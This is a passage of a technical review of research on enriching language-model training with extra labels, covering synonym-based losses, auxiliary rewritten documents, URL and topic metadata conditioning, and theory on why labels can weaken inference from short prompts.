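SenseBERT adds a second target and leaves the first alone. Two studies from Stanford in 2026 changed the word target itself. Ordinary training treats every continuation except the one in the text as wrong, even when another would mean the same. In Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Concept Training for Human-Aligned Language Models*, the example is "this website is safe to browse", which could also have ended in "visit", "search" or "navigate". For each noun, verb or adjective that forms a single token, they took a language model's 200 likeliest continuations and asked a second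 model which of these would preserve the meaning. The chosen words and the original form a set T*, and the loss at that position is

L = (1 − λ) · (−log p(browse)) + λ · (−log Σ p(t)), summed over the words t in T*

Suppose the model gives "browse" a probability of 0.10, "visit" 0.20, and "search" and "navigate" 0.05 each. The ordinary loss is −log 0.10, or 2.30, and the synonym loss is −log 0.40, or 0.92.

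The gradients differ more than the losses do. The network gives each word a score, then converts the scores to probabilities. Ordinary training raises the score of "browse" by 0.90 and lowers that of "visit" by 0.20 (times the step size). The synonym loss raises "browse" by 0.15 and "visit" by 0.30, because it depends only on the total probability of the set and so gives the largest increase to the synonym the model already rated most likely. With λ = 0.5, the score of "browse" rises by 0.53 and that of "visit" by 0.05, so "visit" gains slightly instead of being pushed down.

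*Beyond Tokens* (Iyer, Somani and colleagues, 2026) instead averages −log p(t) over the set, which has the same form as SenseBERT's second term. In the example this gives 2.48, and it is lowest when each of the four words has a probability of exactly 0.25, so a model that minimised it fully would never give the right word more than that, however clearly the context pointed to it. Iyer and colleagues applied the loss only to nouns, and tried hypernyms (more general words, such as "dessert" for "cake") as well as synonyms. They took both kinds from either WordNet or a language model that read the sentence.

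In both studies a concept is a list of words, whereas other researchers extract concepts from a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder.

### The models were already pretrained

Both studies start from finished pretrained models and train them a little further, so neither measures a saving in pretraining. Iyer and colleagues used Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and about 8,000 sentences from YouTube comments, scientific abstracts and New York Times abstracts, all newer than the model. Zhang and colleagues first trained three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 passages from each of two web collections. They later extended the work to nine models from three families and about 8,000 passages. For comparison, Llama-3-8B was pretrained on trillions of tokens.

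These are the first-round results for the 8-billion-parameter model on one of the collections:

| Measure | No further training | Ordinary further training | Synonyms, λ = 0.5 | Synonyms, λ = 1 | Random synonyms, λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people on how related two words are | 0.359 | 0.382 | 0.407 | 0.436 | 0.334 |
| Agreement with people on how similar two sentences are | 0.601 | 0.597 | 0.625 | 0.646 | 0.576 |
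| Clustering score | 0.626 | 0.622 | 0.640 | 0.612 | 0.432 |
| Perplexity on content words (lower is better) | 25.1 | 25.3 | 21.9 | 22.0 | 43.7 |

The first two rows are correlations between human ratings and the similarity of the model's representations. The clustering score is the average similarity of representations within a synonym set minus the average similarity across sets. It improved more in the smallest model, from 0.450 with ordinary training to 0.565 at λ = 1. The score improved because words from different sets moved apart, not because synonyms moved closer together.

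Content words are the single-token nouns, verbs and adjectives, which make up 28 per cent of the text. Unlike perplexity on these words, perplexity over all tokens rose, by less than one point at λ = 0.25 and 0.5. In the larger study, the higher weights left it 1 to 2 points higher on similar text than the same amount of ordinary training did, so by this measure the synonym loss reduced data efficiency.

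As with SenseBERT, later training aimed directly at the task made up for nearly everything the labels had added to similarity scores. In the larger study, models trained with synonyms on the first collection beat ordinary training by half a point to four points (out of 100) on nine sentence-similarity tests. Zhang and colleagues then trained all the variants on 50,000 sentence triplets, with an objective that pulls sentences together if one implies the other and pushes them apart if they contradict each other. Scores rose to between 75 and 82, and the variants of each model, including those trained on random synonyms, ended within a point of each other.

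### Is it the label or the extra text?

A synonym loss adds variety to the targets, puts more weight on content words, and brings in words that were not in the original text. Any of these changes could help without the model learning anything about meaning, so the controls matter.

Replacing the synonyms with random words made the models much worse than ordinary training (last column of the table), so variety alone is not the cause. But this control is harsher than Caruana's shuffled targets, which went to separate outputs and left the main prediction target unchanged. Random synonyms compete with the correct word for probability, so they were bound to hurt performance. The result shows that wrong labels do harm, which is a weaker finding than a benefit from correct labels.

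A more informative control in the larger study gave content words extra weight in the ordinary loss, without any synonyms. Zhang and colleagues matched each of these models to a synonym-trained one with about the same overall perplexity. In every pair, the control model had lower perplexity on content words, so synonyms aren't needed to explain the drop that the first version presented as a sign of a richer training signal. The synonym-trained model agreed better with human similarity ratings in every pair, so this gain does seem to depend on the synonyms.

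To test whether the synonyms could also help as additional text, Zhang and colleagues wrote them into copies of the passages and trained on the copies in the ordinary way. The synonym loss did better on average across 15 tasks that use a model's representations, such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones. Both methods used the same synonyms, so the synonyms were more effective as alternative answers than as additional text, at least for shaping representations.

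Iyer and colleagues found the opposite for next-word prediction. When training and test sentences came from all three of their sources, the hypernym loss gave an ordinary perplexity of 244. Training on sentences rewritten with the same kind of hypernyms gave 56, and ordinary training on repeated sentences gave 63. Averaged over the rewritten copies, the loss at the noun equals their hypernym loss. The gap between 244 and 56 therefore probably comes from the other words in the sentence, which the model also learns to predict from the copies but which the noun-only loss neglects.

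The small advantage of rewritten text, 56 against 63, is also uncertain. Hypernyms from WordNet gave 64, and sentences rewritten with synonyms did worse than their own baseline (141 or 131, against 123). Iyer and colleagues report that concept training does better across seven classification benchmarks, but they compare the best of 32 concept-trained models with the best of 8 ordinary ones, which favours the larger group. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, four of the eight models trained with the synonym loss scored between 33 and 35 per cent, about the same as guessing among three answers, while an ordinary baseline scored 87 per cent.

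### Rewriting whole documents

If extra text is what helps, it doesn't have to come from swapping single words. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training*, tested "auxiliary views", which are new documents rather than labels. Each one explains the content of an existing document in another form, as a blog post, a set of questions and answers, or a textbook chapter. A language model wrote them for 36 recent documents (computer science papers, US court opinions and medical case reports) that were new to the models being trained.

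In most of their experiments, Lee and colleagues continued pretraining finished OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In one experiment that was closer to real pretraining, they resumed training the 7-billion-parameter model from its checkpoint at step 925,000 and ran it for 100 steps with the original data stream and settings. They mixed in text about the 36 documents, with the same number of tokens in each condition, and then asked the model multiple-choice questions.

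| Text mixed in | Stated facts, % correct | Inferences, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| Original documents, repeated | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Originals and nine paraphrases of each | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3 | 50.9 |

The views improved recall of stated facts even though the exact answers appear in them less often than in the originals. However, models trained only on views were worse than those trained on the originals at completing factual statements word for word.

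Paraphrases added almost nothing over plain repetition. In other runs, they helped when batches were small, apparently by preventing overfitting, but the benefit faded as batches grew. Zhang and colleagues used batches of two, while pretraining uses large batches. Swapping one word for a synonym also changes a text less than paraphrasing it does, so synonym-substituted copies would probably add little in pretraining.

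Lee and colleagues had eleven generator set-ups write the views and found no relation between a generator's knowledge of the documents' subjects and how much the model trained on its views learned. That model tended to learn more when the generator produced more distinct text (a correlation of 0.68). These results support the extra-text explanation for learning facts over the possibility that generators passed on their own knowledge. They aren't evidence against labels, because no condition in the study used any.

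The benefit may not extend to the whole of pretraining. Resuming training for 100 steps near the end of a run tests a model that has already learned a great deal. In continued pretraining, the 1-billion-parameter model gained little from the views, while the larger models gained more. A model early in pretraining might also gain little.

Views also take more compute to produce than SenseBERT's labels, which needed only a dictionary lookup. Lee and colleagues generated 1.6 million tokens of views for 211,000 tokens of original documents, nearly eight for each original token.

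## Web addresses, topics and quality scores attached to documents

Some labels are even easier to obtain than those from a dictionary lookup. A web crawler records the address of every page it saves, but developers normally discard the address before pretraining. Gao and colleagues kept it in a method they named MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown".

The paper's motivating example is a set of pages about Tim Cook, the chief executive of Apple, including a meme ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") and a biography. In ordinary training, the network has to infer the kind of page from the words alone. A web address such as en.wikipedia.org provides that information before the first word.

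### How MeCo works

MeCo puts a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document and leaves that line out of the loss. The last 10 per cent of training, called the cooldown, uses documents without addresses, while the learning rate continues to fall on the same schedule.

A model trained with web addresses also needs some training without them if it is to work well without them. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with addresses throughout and tested it without them. It averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks, against 55.7 for ordinary training. Most of the drop came from two multiple-choice tests, CommonsenseQA (64.8 to 37.2) and ARC-Challenge (42.7 to 28.8). Mixing address-free documents evenly into the training data gave an average of 56.4, and saving them for a cooldown at the end gave 56.7. A cooldown of 20 per cent did about as well (56.8), and one of 30 per cent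 did slightly worse (56.2).

MeCo reached this score of 56.7 with 160 billion tokens instead of 240 billion, which is the basis for its data saving of one third. There was no such saving when measured by perplexity.

### How reliable the gain is

Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison with other model sizes and other text. MeCo's advantage was 0.2 points at 600 million parameters, 1.0 at 1.6 billion, 0.6 at 3 billion and 0.6 at 8 billion, though the largest model was trained on only 80 billion tokens. On two other web collections, C4 and RefinedWeb, MeCo improved the 1.6-billion-parameter model's score by 1.1 and 0.8 points. MeCo scored higher in all six comparisons, which would happen by chance about once in 64 times if addresses had no effect.

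The size of the gain is less certain, because each of these figures comes from a single run. To estimate the noise, Gao and colleagues took the ordinary model at 90 per cent of its training and finished training it three times, each time on different text. The average scores were 55.5, 55.6 and 55.7. This check doesn't measure variation that arises earlier in training, such as that from the random starting weights.

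Scores on individual tests also vary more than the average does. Half of MeCo's net gain came from OpenBookQA, where it scored 51.2 and the ordinary model scored 46.0. But the ordinary model had scored 50.2 on this test after 48 billion tokens and 44.2 after 128 billion.

The estimated saving also depends on the score used as the target. Ordinary training on 160 billion tokens reached a final score of 55.7, which MeCo passed between 112 and 128 billion tokens. That is a saving of 20 to 30 per cent, compared with 33 per cent when the target is 56.7. The lower estimate may slightly understate MeCo's saving, because its learning rate had not finished falling at that point.

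In image models, borrowed features and captions helped most early in training. MeCo's advantage instead grew from 0.1 points after 48 billion tokens to 1.5 after 144 billion, then fell to 1.0 by the end of training.

### Addresses replaced by random strings

An address could help because its words hint at the page's content, or because it shows which documents come from the same site. To separate these explanations, Gao and colleagues replaced each site's name with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", that all its pages shared. The average was still 56.7, so grouping the documents appears to be enough.

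Cruder groups worked less well. Keeping only the ending of the site's name, such as "org", gave 56.2. Another run named only the most common 0.2 per cent of sites, which supply about 42 per cent of the data, and marked the rest "unknown". This gave 56.4. Full addresses, which identify the individual page, gave 56.8. These are also single runs, so the smaller differences are weak evidence.

Gao and colleagues also labeled documents by topic. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, to write a short topic for each document based on its beginning, such as "technology leader biography". The model trained with these topics averaged 56.6, nearly the same as with web addresses. But writing the topics took roughly 1,500 hours of processor time, about as much as training the model. The total of about 3,000 hours exceeds the 2,304 hours that ordinary training on 240 billion tokens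 took, so the topics reduced the amount of text needed for training without reducing total computation.

Gao and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons why grouping might help. The network may learn which groups are most useful and give them more weight, or the groups may help it form better-organised representations.

### An attempt to reproduce the result

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, May 2025) compared three kinds of label, using models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. The labels were the full web address, a classifier's score of 3, 4 or 5 for educational value, and a topic and format, such as "Health" and "Knowledge Article", each from a list of 24.

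They left the label empty for a random 10 per cent of the data throughout training, instead of using a cooldown. They tested every model on nine benchmarks, first with the question alone (zero-shot) and then with five solved examples before it (five-shot).

In the five-shot tests, the model trained with web addresses averaged 47.8, against 46.7 for ordinary training, and it was ahead on all nine benchmarks. It matched the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens, 40 per cent fewer than the ordinary model used. In the zero-shot tests, its advantage was only 0.2 points (46.9 against 46.7). Quality scores and topics did not help in either kind of test. Adding a quality score to the address lowered the five-shot average to 46.1, below that of ordinary training.

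Much of the difference between zero-shot and five-shot results comes from one benchmark, WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. The model trained with addresses scored 54.4 on it zero-shot, while the ordinary model scored 57.1. On the other eight benchmarks, addresses raised the average by 0.6 points zero-shot and 1.2 points five-shot. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) proposes that results are weaker with short prompts because labels impair a model's ability to infer hidden properties of a text from little context.

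Fan and colleagues also trained a model with MeCo's own schedule. It averaged 46.2 zero-shot and 46.7 five-shot, which did not beat ordinary training. They suggest that differences in data and models, or in evaluation software, may be the cause. Gao and colleagues used OLMES, which supplies hand-picked examples and takes the better of two answer formats, whereas Fan and colleagues used LM-Eval-Harness.

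These differences are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Fan and colleagues, using the same data, model and evaluation software, did find a gain from addresses when they spread the address-free text evenly through training. The two teams therefore agree that addresses help but disagree about the cooldown, which did slightly better than even mixing for Gao and colleagues and worse for Fan and colleagues. The learning rate may be another cause, since its peak was ten times higher in Gao and colleagues' runs at this model size. Chance may also have played a part, since both comparisons rest on single runs.

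### Finer labels, and labels placed after the document

Topics failed in the May study, which seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' success with them. *Beyond URLs*, a follow-up from November 2025, offers a way to reconcile the two results. Fan and colleagues used the same model and data as the May study but added more detailed versions of the labels. The more detailed quality score had two digits, so a 3 might become 34. For the more detailed topics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated free-form topic and format labels, much as it had for Gao and colleagues.

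They also tried placing each label after the document, so that the network had to predict it. Finally, they tried five new tokens that were the same for every document and so carried no information about individual documents.

The table shows average five-shot scores. Gao and colleagues used ten benchmarks and Fan and colleagues used nine, so each score is comparable only with the score for ordinary training in the same row.

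| Study | Label | Label before the document | Label after the document | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Site name, with cooldown | 56.7 | not tested | 55.7 |
| Fan and colleagues, May | Web address, with cooldown | 46.7 | not tested | 46.7 |
| Fan and colleagues, November | Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| | Quality score, one digit | 46.6 | 47.1 | 46.7 |
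| | Quality score, two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 | 46.7 |
| | Topic and format from fixed lists | 46.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| | Topic and format in free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 | 46.7 |
| | Five identical tokens | 47.1 | not tested | 46.7 |

In the November study, each score above 46.7 is an average over three random seeds. The baseline score, for ordinary training, matches the one in the May study and appears to come from a single run. If that run scored low by chance, all the reported gains are too large. However, several variants that did not help also scored 46.6 or 46.7, which suggests that the baseline is about right.

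Among labels placed before the document, two-digit quality scores and free-form topics helped, but less detailed versions of them did not. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that free-form topics worked and that site endings such as "org" worked less well than full site names.

Models trained with web addresses or two-digit quality scores needed 60 billion tokens to reach the final score of ordinary training, and the model trained with free-form topics needed 80 billion, for data savings of 40 and 20 per cent. These savings are rough estimates, because the models trained with two-digit quality scores and free-form topics finished with the same average score, 47.3, despite the difference in savings.

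### When the network has to predict the label

Free-form topics and one-digit quality scores saved about 20 per cent of the data when placed after the document. Topics from the fixed lists made no difference. This fits the principle that a label adds nothing if a network that predicts the text well can already identify the label. A free-form description is harder to predict and may force the network to summarise more of the document.

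The web address was the most useful label for the model to read but one of the less useful ones for it to predict. One likely reason is that much of an address, such as a page number or the name of an obscure site, can't be inferred from the text, so learning to guess it would teach the model little.

The free-form topics require extra computation, because Llama-3.1-8B had to read the documents and write the labels. At the rate Gao and colleagues report, labelling 100 billion tokens would take more than 900 hours of processor time, while each training run in the May study took about 800. A 20 per cent saving does not make up for this unless developers reuse the labels many times. Llama was also trained on far more text than the new model, so its labels may pass on some of what it had learned. That would make the method partly a form of distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs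 of another. The quality scores need no extra labelling, since FineWeb-Edu already includes them.

### Combining labels

Two useful labels did not help more than one, although they should have if each supplied separate information. A model given both the address and the two-digit quality score learned faster at first but ended at about the level of ordinary training. Placing the address before the document and the one-digit quality score after it gave no improvement over the address alone.

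A site's name is a clue to its quality, so overlap between the labels can explain why the second label adds nothing, but not why adding the quality score to the input removed the benefit of the address. In the May study, Fan and colleagues suggested that the network's own grouping of addresses may conflict with the categories that people assign.

### Which parts of an address matter

Fan and colleagues then separated the address into three parts. In the address of the Wikipedia article on metadata, the prefix is "https://", the domain is "en.wikipedia.org" and the suffix is the rest, which names the article. The average was 46.6 with only the prefix, 47.2 with only the domain, 46.9 with only the suffix and 47.7 with the full address, so the domain and suffix seem to provide complementary information.

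The network's attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier token, is a poor guide to which part of the address improves benchmark scores. A large share of it went to the prefix, which is nearly the same in every address and did not improve the scores. Language models often direct attention to the first tokens of a text regardless of content. Training loss is also a poor guide, because the suffix lowered it almost as fast as the full address did but raised the benchmark average by only 0.2 points.

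Gao and colleagues found almost no difference between site names and full addresses (56.7 and 56.8), but Fan and colleagues found that full addresses scored half a point higher, so it remains unclear how much page-level detail matters. Fan and colleagues did not repeat the test with random strings, so the evidence that grouping is enough comes from one model.

### Tokens that carry no information

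The score of 47.1 with five identical tokens is the result hardest to reconcile with claims about labels. These tokens carry no information about a document, yet they produced about 40 per cent of the gain that addresses did.

The network can still use these tokens because it learns how much attention to pay to each one when reading a particular document. Fan and colleagues examined synthetic documents of three quality levels and found that the network paid less attention to the fourth token when reading high-quality documents. Attention patterns differed more between quality levels than within them, but did not separate this way by topic or format. They interpret this to mean that the network had learned to sort documents by quality without any quality labels.

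The identical tokens also serve as a control, much like the shuffled targets in Caruana's experiments. Addresses are 0.6 points better than the identical tokens, but two-digit quality scores and free-form topics are only 0.2 points better. Part of the benefit of those two labels may therefore come from having extra tokens before the text. Extra tokens don't always help, though, because one-digit scores and fixed topics also add them and had no benefit. A more direct test would give each document another document's label.

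### What probes found inside the models

Fan and colleagues trained probes to recover three properties from the models' representations after about 100 tokens of text. They tested quality on 15,000 documents, topic on 20,000, and authorship on 2,157 *Guardian* articles by 13 writers. The models received no labels during these tests.

At an intermediate layer, the ordinary model had the lowest accuracy on authorship, quality and topic. Models trained with addresses or free-form topics were the most accurate on authorship, and those trained with addresses or two-digit quality scores were the most accurate on quality. There was no clear pattern for topic.

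The authorship result is the most informative of the three, because none of the labels was designed to identify a writer. It suggests that labels can improve a network's representation of properties they do not name. But the probes were small three-layer networks, and the study describes no control with randomised labels. The study does show that probes score higher on stronger models, as they should.

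Better probe scores did not always come with better benchmark results. Placing coarse labels before the document made it easier for probes to recover topics than it was with the ordinary model, but did not raise the benchmark average. The probes also give some support to the idea that predicting a two-digit quality score interferes with learning other things, since the two-digit model represented quality slightly better but topics worse than the model that predicted a one-digit score.

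### Supplying a label when the model is used

All the results so far come from models tested without labels, but a user can also supply a label to influence the output. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com, and placed it before the questions. This raised MeCo's average from 56.7 to 57.2, while the ordinary model gained 0.1.

In a zero-shot test of common-sense questions, MeCo scored 60.9 when given the address of a trivia site and 53.6 when given that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Wikipedia's address also made toxic output less likely. Random strings work as well as addresses in training, but they would not let users control the model this way, because a user could not invent a meaningful one.

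Labels that save no data can still be useful in this way. In the May study, supplying a suitable topic raised the score of the model trained with fixed topics from 46.7 to 47.5. Fan and colleagues also exaggerated the effect of a label. For each possible next token, they computed

score = score without label + γ · (score with label − score without label)

At γ = 1 this is the same as supplying the label, and a higher γ strengthens the label's influence. With a health label and γ = 1.5, GPT-4o rated the model's continuations of 50 medical prompts at 9.1 out of 10, against 8.0 without a label. The same procedure did not improve the ordinary model. A label controls topic and style but not accuracy. With a fashion-blog label and γ = 2, the model attributed Julius Caesar's assassination to "his taste in makeup".

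Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, obtained much greater gains from quality labels at a larger scale. A language model judged documents for expertise, accuracy and other qualities, and gave each document one of five labels from "low" to "high". Cui and colleagues placed these labels before the mathematics and code documents and trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch. It averaged 48.7 on eight benchmarks, compared with 43.1 with ordinary training. Most of the gain was in mathematics and programming.

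Cui and colleagues saw a benefit from coarse quality labels because they supplied a label during the tests, which explains the difference from the finding that coarse quality scores do not help. When they continued training an existing model with labels and tested it without one, it performed about as well as a model trained in the ordinary way. When they tested it with a label, ordinary training needed up to 2.8 times as much computation to match it, even counting the computation spent on labelling. Coarse quality labels seem mainly to teach a model what good text looks like, so that users can ask for it.

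Labels supplied at test time also change what perplexity measures. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on news articles, each preceded by its web address, country and continent. Unlike MeCo's models, these reached a given perplexity with fewer tokens than models trained without labels. But they also received the labels during the test, and a label showing that an article comes from Japan makes its words easier to predict.

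Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether a model changes its answer when the country changes, for example when asked which agency publishes census figures. They gave all the models country labels during the test, so that only training differed. Models with 3 billion parameters switched appropriately on 24.1 per cent of 1,700 question pairs if trained with labels, and on 21.4 per cent if trained without them. At 1 billion parameters the rates were 7.8 and 6.0 per cent, so model size had a far larger effect than the labels.

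*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this use of labels by feeding hundreds of features of the upcoming text through a separate input channel, to improve steering rather than to save data.

### Use in a large model

StepFun filtered the pretraining data for *Step 3.5 Flash* by quality and also began each training example with a readable label giving its type of content (such as code, book or web page), language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion of roughly 17.6 trillion pretraining tokens, the loss included this label, so the network learned to predict it as well as the text. After that, the label stayed in the input, but the loss covered only the text.

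StepFun made the change because it hypothesized that the network had by then learned to use the labels and that further training should concentrate on the text. Gao and colleagues had left labels out of the loss from the start, whereas Cui and colleagues included them throughout pretraining and saw gains. No one has compared these choices at StepFun's scale. In describing the labels, StepFun also doesn't mention a final training phase without them, although Gao and colleagues' model scored more than five points lower when labels were removed only at test time.

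The Step 3.5 Flash report does not compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the labels. It presents similar comparisons for the attention design and describes others for data filtering, but relies on earlier papers for the benefit of labels. The model therefore shows that labelling is practical over trillions of tokens, but does not show how much data, if any, the labels saved.

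## Why document labels can weaken inference from short prompts

People who use a language model rarely supply a web address or topic label, so the model has to infer from the prompt what kind of text it is continuing. Training with labels could improve this inference by teaching the model what each kind of text looks like, or weaken it because the label often gave the answer during training. Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* using artificial text, for which they knew exactly what had produced each string and which continuations were valid.

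### Strings from a hidden set of rules

The text comes from a probabilistic context-free grammar. This is a procedure that starts from one symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols with longer sequences, choosing at random among the replacements its rules allow. "Context-free" means that the options for a symbol don't depend on its neighbours. A tiny grammar with two levels might have these rules:

- S becomes A B.
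- A becomes 00 or 111, with equal probability.
- B becomes 01 or 101, with equal probability.

Starting from S, it can produce four strings: 0001, 00101, 11101 and 111101.

We can now add an alternative set of rules, in which A becomes 00 or 110 and B becomes 11 or 100, and a hidden label that determines which set produces a given string. Under both sets, a string starts with 00 half the time and with 11 half the time, so the first two characters don't reveal the label. The third character often does, because a string that starts with 111 must come from the original rules and one that starts with 110 must come from the alternative.

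Higuchi and colleagues generated strings with five-level grammars. Each level replaces every symbol with two or three new ones, so a finished string has between 32 and 243 characters. Each level has two rule sets, and a binary label determines which one applies to the whole string. The five labels therefore specify one of 2⁵ = 32 grammars.

They trained 12-layer language models that received none, one, three or all five of the labels. Every string began with five slots. In half of the training strings, the slots held the labels that the model was allowed to see, and meaningless mask tokens filled any remaining slots. In the other half, all five slots held mask tokens. The loss excluded the slots. Every model had the same number of extra tokens, so that number can't explain differences between the models, though it might in some of the web experiments.

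### The loss stays the same while short prompts fail

The four models had practically the same loss when all the slots were masked at test time. The models trained with labels had much lower loss when the test included labels. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' perplexity results on web text.

Higuchi and colleagues did find a difference when they trained linear probes to recover the labels from each model's representations, again with the slots masked. They counted an answer as correct only if every label was right, so chance for all five labels is 1 in 32. After five characters of text, probes could recover the labels from the model trained without them, but did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five labels. After 50 to 100 characters, the gap had largely disappeared.

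They then gave each model the beginning of a string, let it write the rest, and checked whether the grammar allowed the result. The table shows the share of valid strings.

| Labels in training | 1-character prompt | 5 characters | 10 characters | 25 characters | 50 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.810 ± 0.059 | 0.834 ± 0.036 | 0.816 ± 0.027 | 0.834 ± 0.019 |
| One | 0.200 ± 0.400 | 0.802 ± 0.159 | 0.820 ± 0.065 | 0.884 ± 0.027 | 0.860 ± 0.018 |
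| Three | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.072 ± 0.088 | 0.884 ± 0.036 | 0.878 ± 0.029 | 0.856 ± 0.019 |
| Five | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.740 ± 0.045 | 0.830 ± 0.030 | 0.824 ± 0.034 |

With a five-character prompt, accuracy fell from 0.81 without labels to 0.07 with three labels and zero with five. The drop is far larger than the error bars. A single label did not reduce accuracy. With a ten-character prompt, accuracy recovered completely for the three-label model and mostly for the five-label model.

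The evidence that labels help with long prompts is weaker. With 25-character prompts, the models trained with one or three labels were 6 to 7 points ahead of the model trained without labels. With 50-character prompts, the lead was only 2 to 3 points and the error bars overlapped. The model trained with all five labels was never clearly ahead.

Higuchi and colleagues don't define the ± values, but they are probably standard deviations over five repeats, because one perfect score and four zeros would give the entry 0.200 ± 0.400. There are very few different one-character prompts, so all-or-nothing scores would make sense for them. It also means that the results for the shortest prompts rest on fewer distinct cases than the others.

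### Averaging over possible sources

The explanation that Higuchi and colleagues propose builds on an older idea. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) describes a pretrained language model as implicitly inferring a hidden concept behind its prompt and predicting accordingly. If x is the prompt, y the continuation and j the hidden label, then

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, j) · p(j | x), summed over the possible labels j

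The factor p(y | x, j) describes what text from source j looks like, and p(j | x) is the probability that the prompt x came from that source. When the label is in the input, the model needs only the first factor, so it is trained to identify the source only on the unlabelled strings.

Suppose that half of a model's training text is cricket reports and half is music reviews, and that the prompt is "The pitch was". If one cricket sentence in 1,000 starts this way and one music sentence in 4,000, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the text is about cricket:

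(0.5 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.00025) = 0.8

Suppose also that the next word is "dry" 40 per cent of the time in cricket reports and never in music reviews. An ideal model would then give "dry" a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

Now compare two imperfect models. The first, trained without labels, identifies the source correctly but predicts cricket reports less accurately, giving "dry" a probability of 30 per cent in them instead of the correct 40 per cent. The second, trained with labels, has the correct figure but still gives both sources equal probability after three words. With a longer prompt that mentions bowlers and wickets, both models give a 99 per cent probability that the text is about cricket.

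| Model and prompt | Probability of cricket | Probability of "dry" in cricket reports | Probability of "dry" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without labels, short prompt | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Trained with labels, short prompt | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Trained without labels, long prompt | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Trained with labels, long prompt | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The model trained with labels does worse on the short prompt and better on the long one, the pattern Higuchi and colleagues report.

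A separate experiment makes it more plausible that models fail to use information already in their input. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) kept an artificial task fixed and varied how many worked examples each model saw in its input during training. Models learned to rely on the examples only in tasks where more examples made a simpler solution possible. A label that directly identifies the grammar also makes a very simple solution possible, although the experiment used worked examples rather than labels.

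### Where the explanation is incomplete

If this explanation were complete, models trained with labels should have higher loss on early characters and lower loss on later ones. Higuchi and colleagues measured the loss at each position and found almost no difference. At position 5 it was 0.8867 without labels and 0.8866 with all five, and at position 50 it was 0.7483 and 0.7479. They suggest that better knowledge of each source offsets worse inference of the source. But the two effects would have to cancel almost exactly at every position, even though under the theory the balance between them changes with the length of the prompt.

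The generation test may partly explain why labels can weaken inference from short prompts. In training, each string follows a single rule set at each level, but the paper defines the test with a pooled grammar, in which each symbol may follow either rule set. A five-character prompt can therefore mix rules in a way that never occurs in training, and labels may make a model less able to handle such a prompt. The test also accepts any string that the pooled grammar allows, so a model can choose the wrong rule set and still produce a valid string. For both reasons, the scores are not a pure measure of how well a model infers the hidden rules.

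The probe result is more direct evidence of poor inference, but a linear probe can miss information that a model represents nonlinearly. The equal losses suggest that the models trained with labels may have had such information.

The theory also predicts that the model trained with all five labels would gain the most from long prompts, because it had the most help learning each grammar, but that model gained the least. Labels clearly made these models worse on very short prompts, though the reason is less certain.

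### When helpful context makes learning much faster

*On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora, 2025), a theoretical paper from the same spring, seems to conflict with this result. It proves that helpful text in the input can exponentially reduce the number of training examples a model needs. As with web addresses, the model is not trained to predict the helpful text.

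Their task is to translate a string through d steps, each with its own phrasebook. Each step shifts all characters one place to the left, moving the first to the end, and then replaces each pair of characters with the pair listed for it in the phrasebook. With alphabets of 10 characters, a phrasebook has 100 rules, so five phrasebooks have only 500. But the shifts mix neighbouring pairs, and after five steps each output character depends on 10 input characters, which have 10 billion possible combinations. A learner who sees only the original string and the final translation can't easily tell which step caused a mistake.

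Zhu and colleagues first trained Meta's 3-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.2-3B, to apply whatever phrasebooks appeared in its input. They then trained it to memorise one fixed set of phrasebooks. At the start of this second stage, the input contained all the rules needed for each string. Over the first 60 per cent of training, they raised the share of rules dropped at random from zero to 100 per cent. When tested with no rules in the input, the model needed about a tenth as many examples as one that never saw the rules. The method failed when the rules were wrong, when they were never dropped, or when the model had not first learned to use phrasebooks.

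The gain occurs because context makes the gradient more informative. If the input contains every rule but one, any error in the translation must come from the missing rule, and the gradient points to the correct replacement. The more rules are missing, the less reliably the gradient identifies each one.

By the theorem, ordinary training with an alphabet of n characters needs at least n^(c·d) examples, where c is a positive constant and d is the number of steps, so the number of examples needed grows exponentially with d. With rules in the input, on the order of n⁶ · d · log d examples are enough, which grows only slightly faster than d.

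The proof relies on strong assumptions:

- The learner is a simplified network with one layer per phrasebook, and it can already follow any phrasebook in its input.
- The input contains correct rules, and training removes them step by step.
- The general bound applies to a search procedure. For gradient descent, the method that developers use, Zhu and colleagues proved a bound only for two steps and left longer translations as a conjecture.

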